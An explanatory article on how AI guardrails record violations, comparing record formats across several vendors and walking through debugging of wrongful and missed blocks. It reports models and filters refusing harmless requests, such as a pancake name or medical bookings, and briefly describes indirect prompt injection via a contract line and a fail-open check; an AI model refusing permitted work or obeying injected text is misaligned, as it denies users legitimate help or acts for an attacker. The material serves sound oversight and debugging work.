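# Guardrail violation records and their use in auditing and debugging deployed AI

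## What is a guardrail, and what does it record when it acts?

A guardrail is a check that runs around an AI model while the model is in use. It inspects the model's input text, its output text or the actions it proposes, and can block, alter or flag them. Because a guardrail sits outside the model, a bank can add one to its chatbot or remove it without retraining the model. Many guardrails also store a violation record when they act, which shows which guardrail fired, on which interaction, and what the system did next.

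These models are mostly large language models, which take in text and generate text in reply. A deployed assistant consists of such a model and ordinary software that passes it the user's messages, fetches documents and carries out actions. Engineers call an assistant an agent when it works through a task by taking actions.

Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, describes a guardrail as a set of controls. Each control specifies a risk, where to scan for it, and what to do when the scan detects it. Foundry can scan at four intervention points: user input, tool call, tool response and output.

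### One request through an assistant

Suppose an employee asks a company's AI assistant to find the contract with a supplier, summarise it and email the summary to the supplier's lawyer. That message is the user input. A guardrail can scan it before the model receives it, for example to check for wording meant to make the model disregard its instructions.

The model cannot open the company's files itself. It generates a tool call, a short structured request that names a function (search the contracts) and its arguments (the supplier's name). A guardrail can inspect the call before the surrounding software executes it. The software then returns the tool response, here the text of the contract. A guardrail should check this text too, because an outsider may have written it. A line in the contract could instruct the model to forward other files, an attack that security researchers call indirect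 prompt injection. Some applications fetch documents before the model runs and paste them into the prompt, so the retrieved text arrives together with the user input.

Next the model generates a second tool call, to send the email. Microsoft uses almost the same case to illustrate its Agent Control Specification, an open format for writing rules about agents. In Microsoft's example, a rule checks the recipient's address before the email tool runs and denies the call if the address is outside the company. The model then writes its final output, which tells the employee that the summary is ready but the email was not sent. A guardrail can also scan this output before the employee sees it.

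With a guardrail at every point, this small errand involved five inspections, two of them on tool calls. Four found nothing wrong.

Other sources classify guardrails differently. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes only input and output guardrails, but it counts tool results and stored memories as input and tool calls as output. Microsoft's specification lists eight points at which a guardrail can act, including the agent's start-up and shutdown. An entry marked "input" may therefore refer to something the user typed or to a web page the user never saw.

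### Kinds of check

The simplest check is a fixed rule or pattern, such as a search for digits in the format of a card number. It takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time, but it misses anything its writer did not foresee.

A trained classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories such as hate or self-harm, often with a score or severity level. Llama Guard, a family of small language models adapted for this job, is a well-known example. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents an alternative tool, illustrates the weakness of such classifiers with `rm -rf /`, a command that erases a computer's files. Llama Guard's classification of the command will vary with the surrounding text, even though the command itself is dangerous and its effects can't be undone.

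Developers can also have a second language model judge the content, using written instructions about what to look for. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a customer-support assistant whose guardrail model only checks whether the user is asking for help with maths homework. The judge returns yes or no with written reasoning, and a yes stops the run. In practice, judges and classifiers overlap. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) compared four designs, including a purpose-trained classifier, and chose a general language model to classify both input and output because it offered the best balance of speed, simple deployment and performance across different agents.

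Permission rules for tools, such as the email rule above, work differently because they test an action against a policy and need not judge the tone or topic of any text. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote their policies in Lean 4, a programming language made for machine-checked proofs, and tested every proposed tool call against them. On a benchmark of agent tasks, with five models of different sizes, unguarded agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbade, and guarded agents executed none. However, the guardrail would allow a harmful call that the policy permits, and would record no violation.

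Deployers often combine these checks. Flowable, a workflow software vendor, describes using fixed constraints to catch obvious problems cheaply, outside services for standard safety checks, and a model-based guardrail for cases that require context to judge.

A system prompt, the instructions a deployer places before the conversation, is not a guardrail in this sense. Microsoft calls such prompts useful but unenforceable because they sit in the same stream of text as the user's messages and possibly an attacker's. They also produce no verdict, so when a model fails to follow one, no record is created.

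### Verdict, enforcement action and model refusal

The verdict is the result of the check, for example "personal data found, high confidence". The enforcement action is what the system then does: allow the content, flag it, redact part of it, ask a human, switch to another model or block. A Microsoft tracing library records the two separately, using one function for the finding, with its risk category, severity and score, and another for the decision to allow or deny. Other products do not separate them. Google Cloud's *View Model Armor trace spans* describes one field as holding "the verdict or action", and the Agent Control Specification uses "verdict" for an instruction to allow, warn, deny or escalate.

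The distinction matters because the same verdict can lead to different outcomes, often depending on a setting. In Foundry, a control on a bare model can either annotate content or annotate and block it, while a control on an agent can only annotate and block. Engineers call the annotate-only setting detect-only mode, in which the guardrail stores its verdict without interfering.

The action can also depend on what the deployer's software asked for in that request. Anthropic runs safety classifiers on every request to its model Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a request that trips a classifier is normally refused, but if the deployer has named a fallback model, that model answers instead. The request is still refused if the fallback model is overloaded or if a server-side tool, such as web search, has already run within the request.

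A guardrail's response can also depend on earlier attempts. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes guardrails that can answer a faulty tool call with corrective feedback and let the agent try again. Once the agent has used up its retries, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a human. The same fault may therefore get feedback on the first attempt and a block on the last. This means the number of blocks can differ from the number of violations, and it may fall only because someone changed a setting.

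A record marked "blocked" doesn't show when the system stopped. OpenAI's library lets developers run an input check before the main agent starts or, to save time, alongside it. In the second case, the agent may already have done some work when the check stops it. Anthropic's classifiers can cut off an answer after part of it has reached the deployer's software and perhaps the user's screen.

A model refusal is a separate event, in which the model itself declines the request because of how its developer trained it. The two safeguards can be used separately. Anthropic, for example, supplies Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that decline requests and Claude Mythos 5 without them. But a classifier block and a model refusal are easy to confuse in the data. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, point out that both reach the deployer with the stop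 reason "refusal". An accompanying category, such as "cyber" or "bio", identifies the classifier. That category can be empty, so a deployer who has stored only "refusal, no category" cannot tell whether a guardrail fired or the model declined. A model may also decline in an ordinary, polite paragraph, in which case no guardrail has acted and there is no violation record.

Bricken and colleagues describe Fable 5's classifiers as deliberately conservative, so that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. A chemist whose question triggers one learns something about the classifier's threshold, but not what the model would have answered.

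### Logs, traces and spans

Violation records build on older software monitoring practices. OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for monitoring data, defines a log in its *Observability primer* as a message with a timestamp. A log need not belong to a particular request, and on its own it usually lacks context, such as which part of the program produced it. A span records one operation, including its name, timing and other details. A trace links all the spans from one request under a shared identifier, usually as a tree with the request at the root and operations such as model calls and database look-ups below it.

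Each guardrail check has its own span in this tree. In its tracing library, Microsoft recommends placing each of these spans under the operation the check protects, and one operation may have several. In the contract example, the denied email would appear as a guardrail span under the second tool call.

The violation record is the entry for that single denied call, while the audit trace is everything the system recorded about the interaction, including the four checks that passed. For example, according to NVIDIA's *Span Reference*, one of the two engines in its open-source NeMo Guardrails library writes a span for every check that runs and adds a "stop" mark only to the spans of checks that blocked the request. Extracting only the marked spans gives the violation records but leaves out the evidence that the other checks ran.

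If a log records only violations, the absence of a record can mean that the check ran and found nothing or that it never ran. The second can happen in Foundry, where an agent's guardrail completely replaces the guardrail of the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, a deployer scans for violent content on the model, then gives the agent a guardrail that covers only user input and output. Nothing scans that agent's tool calls for violence, so they never produce a violation record. Similarly, in OpenAI's library, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer.

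Some events can be understood only by looking at several turns together. After one of Anthropic's classifiers sends a conversation to a fallback model, the system may route later turns straight to that model for about an hour. Those turns carry no marker of a switch because no classifier stopped them. A deployer who keeps only violation records would therefore have the original verdict but no record of the later turns it affected.

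### Who runs the guardrail, and who holds the record

A model's provider can run guardrails on its own servers, as Anthropic does. A cloud platform that resells access to models can also run them, as Microsoft does in Foundry, where models come with a default guardrail. The deployer, the organisation that puts the assistant to use, can add its own with a library such as OpenAI's or NVIDIA's. These layers can be combined. Documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, shows a request to Claude Fable 5 coming back through Amazon's platform with the explanation that it breached Anthropic's usage policy. If the customer were an insurer that also ran its own checks, three organisations would have handled the same message.

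The insurer and Anthropic may each hold a different part of the record. The insurer receives a category and a sentence of explanation. The fields Anthropic documents for such a refusal don't include a score, so any score the classifier computed stays with Anthropic. Anthropic can't see a tool call that the insurer's own guardrail stopped inside the insurer's software. The records may also use different names for the same event. Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports Anthropic's "refusal" as "content_filter".

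OpenTelemetry describes how software can link spans into one trace, wherever they originate, by passing identifying context from service to service. This depends on every organisation along the way forwarding the context and sharing its spans afterwards. A common format would help, but OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* have the status "Development".

UiPath's *Monitoring guardrails*, written for the automation company's customers, recommends keeping these records for troubleshooting, adjusting thresholds and auditing. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, starts from the observation that even a correct final answer does not show whether the tool calls behind it were justified, or where a failure began. Debugging, incident investigation and auditing demand the most from the records. An engineer debugging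 a guardrail wants to know why it stopped a harmless request or let a harmful one through. An incident investigator has to reconstruct what the system did and in what order. An auditor, often from outside the organisation, has to judge whether the guardrails work as their owner claims, across thousands of interactions that nobody has read.

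## What does a violation record contain?

A violation record is a set of named fields, and each vendor chooses its own. Four publicly documented systems illustrate the variation: Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several suppliers; Microsoft Foundry; NeMo Guardrails; and the Claude API, through which a deployer's software sends requests to Claude models. All four can return guardrail results to the deployer's software as structured data, often in the same response as the model's answer. The deployer then has to store the results.

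The contents also depend on what the developer requested. NVIDIA's *Logging and Debugging Guardrails Generated Responses* explains that NeMo Guardrails returns its detailed log only if the request enables each part by name. AWS's *GuardrailTraceAssessment* defines a Bedrock record in which every field is optional, so a program that reads the record cannot rely on any field being present. The Claude API includes refusal details by default, but a dashboard that counts only errors will miss classifier refusals because the API returns them as successful responses with status code 200.

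### Which check fired, and on what

Foundry's records are the easiest to read, because they have one entry per check and separate the prompt from the completion, the text that the model generated. The sample response in Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, which covers the older version of the Foundry portal, contains twelve entries. Six record checks of the prompt for hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, profanity and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. The other six record checks of the completion. Only one of the twelve checks detected anything, which was code in the completion that matched code in a public repository.

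Bedrock also separates input from output. AWS's *GuardrailAssessment* lists four parts that each assessment in a Bedrock agent trace can have: content, sensitive information, topics and words.

NeMo Guardrails calls each guardrail a rail and records its name and its type, such as input or output. Its log is more detailed than the others because it lists the actions each rail executed and every call those actions made to a language model. In NVIDIA's sample summary, one request took 2.85 seconds and involved five model calls. One call checked the input in 0.56 seconds, and another checked the output in 0.31 seconds.

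The Claude API returns a policy category instead of the name of a check. In June 2026, Bricken and colleagues listed three categories for Claude Fable 5: offensive cybersecurity, biology, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic's current documentation lists five. One of the additions, "frontier_llm", covers requests that could help someone develop a competing AI model, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. A deployer who counts every refusal as a safety violation would therefore include some refusals that concern only those terms.

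A Claude refusal also has no field for the intervention point. The response includes a count of output tokens (words or parts of words), and a count of zero means the classifier acted before the model produced any output. But the count doesn't show whether the trigger was the user's question, a document the application inserted into the prompt, or an earlier message in the conversation.

### Severity, score and threshold

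Foundry rates severity as safe, low, medium or high for its four main harm categories. Most of its other checks return only whether they detected something. Microsoft's example configuration filters content of medium or high severity and lets low-severity content through.

The record does not include the threshold, so an entry that reads "violence, medium, not filtered" is ambiguous. The deployer may have set the threshold at high or put the filter in detect-only mode. Foundry returns the same fields in both cases, so only someone who knows the settings at the time can tell which it was.

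Bedrock's top-level records have no score field. Any confidence level, filter strength or matched word is stored in the nested object for each policy, so a deployer who stores only the top level loses it.

When the check is a language model, NeMo Guardrails can record the full prompt the model received and the reply it gave. An engineer can then see the exact instructions the model had when it blocked something, although any reasons in the reply may not be the real cause of the verdict. The spans of NeMo's default engine show whether a reply came from a cache, in which case the model did not evaluate the content again. They also include each action's simple parameters, so a threshold would appear there if the developer had supplied it as a parameter.

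### The action and the reason for it

AWS's *GuardrailTrace* defines the trace for Bedrock agents, in which the action is either INTERVENED or NONE. These values don't distinguish a blocked answer from an answer with one phone number masked. Bedrock's record for direct requests to a model has a field for the reason but no action field alongside it. GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, uses another format. According to AWS's *BedrockGuardrailDetails*, it shows whether the guardrail intervened, whether it was inspecting input or output, and which content filters matched. An organisation that uses all three products has to reconcile records in different formats from the same vendor.

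Foundry marks each entry as filtered or not filtered and, for personal data, shows whether the system redacted the text. In NeMo's newer, experimental engine, the span with the stop mark includes a readable reason for the block only if the developer has turned on content capture, which stores message text. NVIDIA leaves content capture off by default because messages can contain sensitive data, so by default the span shows which rail fired but doesn't give the reason.

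The Claude API adds a sentence of explanation to the category. Anthropic tells developers to display this text but not to parse it with software, because the wording may change. In June, its example explanation for a cyber refusal referred to "restrictions on violative cyber content", while the current example describes a request that "could enable cyber harm". A deployer that sorted its records by searching for the earlier phrase could have wrongly concluded that cyber refusals had stopped.

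When a fallback model takes over, the response marks the handover with the names of the model that declined and the model that continued, along with the category of the refusal. A separate list has an entry for every attempt and shows which later turns went straight to the fallback model.

### The text that triggered the check

Somebody usually has to read the blocked text to decide whether a block was right, but guardrail systems differ in whether they keep that text. Bedrock's record for direct requests has a field for the model's output. If the deployer keeps that output, an investigator can compare what the model wrote with what the user received.

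In NeMo's experimental engine, the output field for the whole request holds the text that the caller received, which is the refusal message if the response was blocked. The model's original output is in the span for the model call, if content capture was on.

With the Claude API, some text is lost altogether. If a classifier interrupts an answer midway and a fallback model takes over, a response that isn't streamed omits what the first model wrote but still includes the number of tokens. The deployer might learn that the first model wrote 200 tokens before the classifier stopped it, but have no way to read them.

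Foundry's groundedness check tests whether the source material supports the answer, and in annotate-only mode the result can include the start and end positions of the relevant passage in the completion. A match with public code comes with a link to the repository and its licence. For personal data, Microsoft documents only three yes-or-no values: detected, filtered and redacted. An engineer can't tell from those fields whether the check detected a name, a card number or a harmless order number. One reason to leave the text out is that logging every blocked card number would create a collection of card numbers.

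### Versions, passes and skipped checks

Guardrails change over time, and a verdict is hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it. Bedrock records this most fully. AWS's *AppliedGuardrailDetails* lists the identifier, version, origin and ownership of the guardrail that the service applied. GuardDuty's current format can list up to ten guardrails for one finding, and AWS's *BedrockGuardrail* gives each a version, which is a number, DRAFT or ENFORCED. A version number is better evidence than DRAFT, because the owner may have edited the draft since the event.

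The fields that the other three vendors document don't include a guardrail version. If a Foundry customer tightens a filter on Tuesday, the documented fields in Monday's and Wednesday's records don't show that the rule changed. NeMo Guardrails does record the name of the language model that performed a check, which helps if the supplier replaces that model, but it doesn't record the version of the instructions that the rail gave the model.

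Systems also differ in how they record passes. Foundry lists checks that found nothing alongside those that found something, and NeMo's log lists every rail it activated. Bedrock can store an entry with the action NONE. The Claude API leaves its refusal details empty when a response ends for any reason other than a refusal. Anthropic's classifiers run on every request to Fable 5, so an ordinary answer implies a pass, but the response does not explicitly record one.

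None of the four formats has a field for a check that should have run and didn't. Foundry's groundedness check, for example, is available only for streaming responses and in four regions. A response from another region has no groundedness entry, just like a response from a deployment whose owner never turned the check on. In NeMo's experimental engine, one of the functions for running checks without generating an answer runs with tracing disabled, so it produces no spans even when every check runs correctly.

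The table compares the four formats. "Not recorded" means the documented fields don't include the item, though a deployer may be able to add it from other sources.

| | Bedrock | Foundry (classic) | NeMo Guardrails | Claude API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which check | Policy type: content, sensitive information, topic or word | Named category or detector | Name of the rail | Policy category, sometimes empty |
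| Intervention point | Input or output | Prompt or completion | Type of rail, such as input or output | Not recorded; token counts show only whether output had begun |
| Score or severity | Not recorded at top level; any detail is in nested policy objects | Four levels for main harm categories; mostly yes or no for others | No dedicated field; the checking model's reply, if logged | Not recorded |
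| Threshold | Not recorded at top level | Not recorded | Only if it is a parameter of the action or part of the logged prompt | Not recorded |
| Matched text | Not recorded at top level; full model output optional | Position for groundedness; source link for code; neither for personal data | No dedicated field; surrounding text, if logged | Not recorded |
| Action | Intervened or none, or a reason, depending on the record | Filtered or not; redacted or not for personal data | Stop mark on the blocking rail | Refusal, or a handover to a named model |
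| Guardrail version | In the details of the applied guardrail | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Checks that passed | Overall result NONE | Listed one by one | Listed one by one | Not recorded |
| Checks that were skipped | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |

### The attempt at a common format

A company that uses two of these systems has to convert their records to a common format before it can count violations across both. A December 2025 draft proposal to OpenTelemetry would address this by defining a standard span called "apply_guardrail", which any guardrail product could use to record a check.

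Microsoft's tracing library already has a span of this kind. Its documentation page, *Interface GuardrailDetails*, lists fifteen fields, including the type of content inspected, the decision, a reason, the name and version of the guardrail, and the version of the policy it applied. One field shows whether the guardrail modified the content. Another holds a hash of the input, a short code computed from the text. The same text always gives the same hash, so an investigator can match a record to a stored message even though the record doesn't contain the message.

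One check can produce several findings. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* has fields for each finding's category, severity and score, and a metadata field for notes such as "pattern:ssn" or "count:3", which describe what the check found without repeating any personal data.

These formats cover much of what the four vendors leave out, but most of it is optional. Only two of the span's fifteen fields are required, the type of content and the decision, so a record containing only "model input, deny" would be valid.

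Microsoft's example opens the span with the decision "allow", runs the check, records a finding of hate speech with a score of 0.95, and then changes the decision to "deny". If the check crashed before that last step, the span could still show "allow" even though nothing had approved the content. Anyone reading such spans should therefore look for an accompanying error before treating "allow" as a pass.

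Sources conflict on whether OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are finished. Business Tech Navigator reports that the project has released a stable specification. OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, describes the core fields for model calls as "Stable / Release Candidate" and those for agents as still in development.

Evidence from the project itself suggests otherwise. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* labelled the whole set "Development". The project then moved the conventions to their own repository, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice at the old address, directs readers there. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that on 21 August 2026 the status in that repository was still "Development" and the project had made no official release. A vendor's post is not ideal evidence, but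 this one gives the date of its check, and NVIDIA also warns its users that the names can still change.

The guardrail span had not reached even that stage. *Gen AI*, OpenTelemetry's old register of field names, lists nine standard operations, such as "chat" and "execute_tool", but not "apply_guardrail". It could have been added since the move to the new repository, but Wang's account of that repository covers operations for planning and memory and mentions none for guardrails, so the draft seems to have still been a proposal in late August. Developers can use the name anyway, because OpenTelemetry permits custom operation names where no standard one applies, but other companies' tools may not recognise it.

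Kube Agentic Networking is a project for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. Its proposal, *Observability in Agentic Networking*, builds on OpenTelemetry's names and fills a gap in Microsoft's fields by separating the decision (allow or deny) from the outcome of the check (success, failure or unknown). A reader could then distinguish a denial because a rule matched from a denial because the guardrail broke down. Under the proposal, a record should have an entry naming the deciding rule and may have others for rules that the system evaluated but that did not decide the matter. If access fails only because no rule allowed it, the record names a "default-deny" rule and marks it as implicit.

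In the proposal's main guardrail example, an agent tries to send an email that contains a social security number and a card number. A gateway, a server that all the agent's tool calls pass through, blocks the call. The guardrail span records the two types of data, a confidence of "high", and the part of the call where the guardrail found them, but not the numbers themselves. The gateway's span shows an error, but the agent's span for the same tool call has the status "OK", so someone who collected only the agent's spans would conclude that the email had been sent.

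### A worked example

The following case and its record are invented. A customer asks a bank's assistant why a payment to a builder failed. The assistant retrieves the payment file, finds that the builder's account has closed, and writes an answer that quotes the builder's eight-digit account number. The bank doesn't allow full account numbers in chat, so a check on the final output replaces the digits and lets the rest of the answer through. The stored entry might look like this:

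```
time:                2026-09-14 10:42:07.318 UTC
trace_id:            7c1e04b9
guardrail:           account-number-check, version 14
threshold:           0.80
mode:                enforce
intervention_point:  final output
content:             answer 5521, hash 9f2c...e1
check_status:        completed
verdict:             bank account number, score 0.97
matched_at:          characters 212-219
action:              redact
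delivered:           answer 5521-r, hash 41d7...0a
model:               assistant-model, version 2026-08
other_checks:        user input, attack: passed
                     retrieved document, attack: skipped, timeout
                     final output, harmful content: passed
```

The time and the trace identifier show when this happened and in which interaction. An engineer can also use the identifier to find the span for the retrieval. If the bank has kept the file's contents, the engineer can confirm there that the number came from the payment file and that the model didn't make it up.

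The next three fields record the check's version, threshold and mode. Version 14 acted on any score of 0.80 or above, and it was set to enforce its verdict. In detect-only mode, it would have reached the same verdict, but the customer would have seen the number.

The intervention point, the content reference and the matched position show what the check inspected and where in the text it found a problem. The entry omits the matched digits. To see them, an authorised reviewer can open answer 5521 in a separate store, use the hash to confirm that it is the text that was checked, and read characters 212 to 219.

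The status shows that the check finished, and the verdict gives its result. The action is the response the system selected, and the "delivered" field records what the customer received. These can differ if, for example, the redaction software masks only seven of the eight digits or fails after the guardrail has selected an action.

The model's version identifies which system wrote the original text, which matters if a later version stops quoting account numbers. The last field shows what else ran. In this record, it shows a problem unrelated to the account number. The check for hidden instructions in the retrieved document timed out, and the system let the document through, which engineers call failing open. The customer's answer was probably fine, but an attacker who could write text into payment files could have gotten hidden instructions past the check that morning.

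Even this full entry doesn't show whose account number was redacted. If it was the customer's own, the bank might regard the redaction as a mistake. Someone would have to open the payment file to find out.

Existing formats would record much less of the event. Foundry's documented fields for personal data would record it as only three yes-or-no values. The rail spans in NeMo's experimental engine have a field for marking a block but not a redaction.

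### The minimum set of fields

Some of these details are optional. The matched position, for example, saves a reviewer time, but the reviewer could also find the match by searching the answer. The following fields, however, are necessary for debugging, incident investigation or auditing.

- A trace identifier and a time. Without them, an investigator cannot connect the verdict to the documents and tool calls around it or put events in order.
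- The guardrail's name and version, with the threshold and mode in force. An engineer who replays the interaction and gets a different verdict needs these to tell a changed guardrail from one that gives inconsistent results. For replaying the assistant's side, the engineer needs the model's version as well.
- The intervention point and a reference to the exact content. If nobody can recover the text, nobody can decide whether the guardrail was right to flag it. A hash alone is not enough, because it can only confirm a copy that someone has kept.
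- The verdict, with its category and any score. A bare "blocked" doesn't separate a leaked account number from a suspected attack.
- The enforcement action and what the system delivered. An investigator needs both to establish whether harmful content reached a user or a tool.
- The status of every check that should have run, including those that passed, failed or never started. Without these, an auditor cannot calculate how often the guardrail fires or notice that someone switched it off.

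A deployer can supply many of the missing items by logging its own settings with each response, such as the thresholds it chose in Foundry and the version of its NeMo configuration that was live. It cannot do the same for a classifier that runs on a provider's servers.

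## How do engineers use the records to debug a guardrail?

When a guardrail blocks a harmless request, an engineer can work back from the violation record to the cause. Violations that the guardrail misses leave no violation record, so the engineer usually has to start from a complaint.

Many of the documented cases come from Microsoft Q&A, a public forum where customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, describe problems and moderators or other users reply. These are customers' own accounts, and several end without a confirmed cause, but they show which steps of the procedure fail in practice.

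### When a guardrail blocks a harmless request

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant how to kill a standing order and gets the reply "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The customer complains, and an engineer has to find out what happened.

The engineer starts by finding the trace by its identifier or, if the customer doesn't have one, by the account and time. AWS's *Troubleshooting and monitoring Amazon Bedrock Guardrails usage with Amazon CloudWatch* gives a query that retrieves every logged request in one category, such as financial advice. In its example, the developer's own code turns tracing on, reads the guardrail's result and writes it to the log. A team that had neither written such code nor turned on Bedrock's automatic logging would have nothing to search.

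Redpanda sells a gateway that sits between applications and models. As with the Claude API, searching for errors may not find a block. According to Redpanda's *Review Blocked Requests*, when the guardrail blocks an agent's call, the agent normally receives an error with the code "guardrail_intervened", but a person in a chat window receives the blocked message as if it were the model's reply. The bank's customer would be using a chat window, so the engineer would need to look in the trace, where Redpanda records both kinds of block.

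Next, the engineer identifies the check that fired and its intervention point. For NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA recommends finding the rail that stopped the request in the list of activated rails, then reading the checking model's logged prompt and reply. With the newer engine's log, the engineer can also tell a policy block from a rail that malfunctioned. Redpanda's gateway rejects a request with error 502 if it can't complete a check, and the documentation advises looking at the guardrail's login credentials and server region. Changing a threshold would not help in such a case, because the customer's wording didn't cause the block.

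Some services don't name the check that blocked a response. In *Content filters hitting with no explanation despite being set to annotate only*, LaBossiere (2026) described asking GPT 5.2 what a certain company does and getting a refusal with the reason "content_filter", but the field that should have listed the filters was empty. A filter for copyrighted text had fired the day before, and LaBossiere had since set it to detect-only mode. A volunteer moderator blamed a built-in safety layer that customers can't configure, which is plausible, but nobody from Microsoft confirmed it in the thread. The moderator suggested checking that the policy was assigned to the deployment, looking in a separate field for results on the prompt, and retrying with a neutral question and then without the system prompt. If none of this worked, the remaining options were diagnostic logs and a support ticket. Google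 Cloud's *Safety and content filters* also includes a sample response in which the reason for the block is "unspecified".

### Ruling out a model refusal

Before adjusting a guardrail, an engineer has to confirm that the guardrail intervened. Sometimes the response makes this clear. In *Azure OpenAI content filter 400 errors* (Rota, 2026), requests failed with error code 400, which a Microsoft moderator attributed to a filter that checks each request before the model responds.

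A polite apology is harder to interpret. Yoshioka (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, found that GPT-4.1 declined the single word "dorayaki", a Japanese pancake, in one Japanese script but accepted it in another, even though he had turned off all the content filters. A Microsoft moderator concluded that the model itself was probably refusing, but also mentioned an "internal risk classifier", which would be a separate check. The response had the status "incomplete", which is odd for a model refusal because a model that declines in a full sentence has completed its answer. Yoshioka's script didn't print the accompanying reason, the field that had at least identified a content filter in LaBossiere's case. Printing it would have been a sensible next step.

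### Recovering the exact text

The engineer then needs the text the guardrail inspected, which may be much longer than the user's last message. Kong's *AI Azure Content Safety Policy* describes a gateway that can send either the whole chat history or only the user's messages to be checked. If the bank's gateway sent the whole history, the trigger might have been an earlier complaint that the fees were "killing me". An engineer who tested only the question about the standing order would then see it pass. Kong's gateway stores the raw text of a blocked request only if the deployer has turned on that option.

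In agents, the trigger may be something that no person wrote. *Responses API with MCP Tool attached to o3-deep-research is failed* (Muru S, 2026) describes a research model that searches and reads files over many steps. A content filter stopped some runs partway, including one on a file that contained only a few company names. A Microsoft moderator explained that the filter also inspects the model's search queries, the text that tools return, and the model's internal reasoning. When the filter fires, the service discards the reasoning, so nobody can identify the exact trigger afterwards. The moderator suggested adding a line of background to very short files, which might stop the blocks but wouldn't reveal their cause. An engineer could narrow down the source by repeating the research with half of the files, then half of those.

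### Replaying the guardrail

Once the engineer has recovered the text, they can replay it through the guardrail alone, using the version and threshold that were live when the block occurred. If the guardrail blocks the text again, the engineer has a reliable test case. If it doesn't, the guardrail may have changed, the text may be incomplete, or the guardrail's output may vary between runs.

If a blocked prompt passes on a single replay, engineers can't tell whether the filter has changed or just gives inconsistent results. Donoher (2025) reported in *Updates to content filtering?* that Azure's self-harm filter blocked the same prompt about 60% of the time. The prompt turned incident reports into structured data, and the filter probably blocked it because the reports described injuries. At that rate, if the runs are independent, one replay has a 40% chance of passing even when nothing has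 changed. Five passes in a row would happen only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01), so they would be fairly good evidence of a change.

A few weeks later, Donoher found that the same prompt passed consistently with the same model and filter settings. A volunteer moderator replied that Microsoft can update the classifier without announcing it and publishes no changelog. Donoher couldn't go back to July's classifier to test whether an update explained the difference, whereas Bedrock's customers can name a guardrail version in their requests.

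Replay is also difficult when a rule depends on what happened earlier in the run. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment that ran stored agent logs through a monitor that checks sequences of events. The monitor caught most attacks, but it also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs because the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. An engineer who replays a rule such as "send no payment without approval" on logs like these would find violations that never happened.

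### Changing one setting and testing it

Once the engineer can reproduce the block, they change one setting and run the case again. Which setting to change depends on the check. For a content filter, Redpanda suggests lowering the strength for the category that triggered the block. For personal data, it suggests narrowing the patterns, because code often contains strings that look like personal details. A block on a forbidden topic may need a tighter definition of the topic.

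Changing several things at once can fix a problem without revealing its cause. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (2026) reported that a deployment refused ordinary requests, such as booking medical appointments, with the violence and self-harm filters at their least restrictive setting. One person who replied blamed a built-in safety layer, while a Microsoft moderator suspected that the newer model was more restrictive. The refusals reportedly stopped when Mujtaba moved the deployment to another Azure region, which led someone to suggest that server load or the staggered release of safety updates had caused them. Moving regions could have changed any of these, so nobody knows what caused the refusals or whether they will return.

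Finally, the engineer adds the case to a regression test, a stored set of requests with the correct action for each, which the team reruns after every change. In *AgentWall*, Aravind (2026) tested a guardrail for agents on developers' own computers in this way. The guardrail checks each proposed action against written rules and allows it, denies it or asks a human. It passed 13 of 14 tests with the default rules, and its log captured all 50 decisions made during the session.

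AgentWall denied `rm -rf /tmp/test`, a command that deletes one temporary folder, when it should have sent the command to a human for approval. A rule meant to block the disk-erasing command `rm -rf /` matched any command that began with those characters, and it fired before the rule that required human approval.

The log alone would not have exposed this error, because it correctly recorded a denial that was wrong only when compared with the test's expected answer. As Aravind describes them, the entries show whether the policy or a rate limit made the decision but not which rule, so an engineer would have to search the policy file for it. If the engineer fixed the error by making the deny rule match only the exact command `rm -rf /`, a command to delete every user's files in `/home` would go to a human instead of being denied outright. The regression test should therefore include dangerous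 commands similar to the harmless one. Aravind's test was small and he ran it on his own product, so the result of 13 out of 14 is weak evidence of how AgentWall would perform in ordinary use.

### When a violation gets through

Now suppose the bank's assistant shows a customer someone else's account number, and the customer reports it. The violation records won't include the interaction, because no guardrail fired. The engineer has to search for it by time, the customer's account or the leaked text, which is possible only if the bank also keeps audit traces of interactions without violations.

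The engineer then works out where the content entered. For example, the number might have come from a retrieved document before the model copied it into its answer, so a guardrail could have caught it in either the document or the answer. For each of these points, the engineer checks whether the trace contains a pass, an error or no entry.

| Possible cause | What the trace is likely to contain | How to confirm it |
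|---|---|---|
| The check was not attached | No entry for the check on any request that took this route | Send text that should trigger it along the same route |
| The system skipped the check | Entries on other requests, but an error or nothing on this one | Look for timeouts, routing differences and disabled settings |
| The score fell below the threshold | A completed check that passed, perhaps with a score | Replay the text with a stricter threshold |
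| The check covered the wrong category | A completed check that passed, or a finding under another category | Replay the text with the other categories turned on |
| The check saw only part of the text | A completed check that passed, perhaps with a count of characters | Compare the inspected text with the full text |

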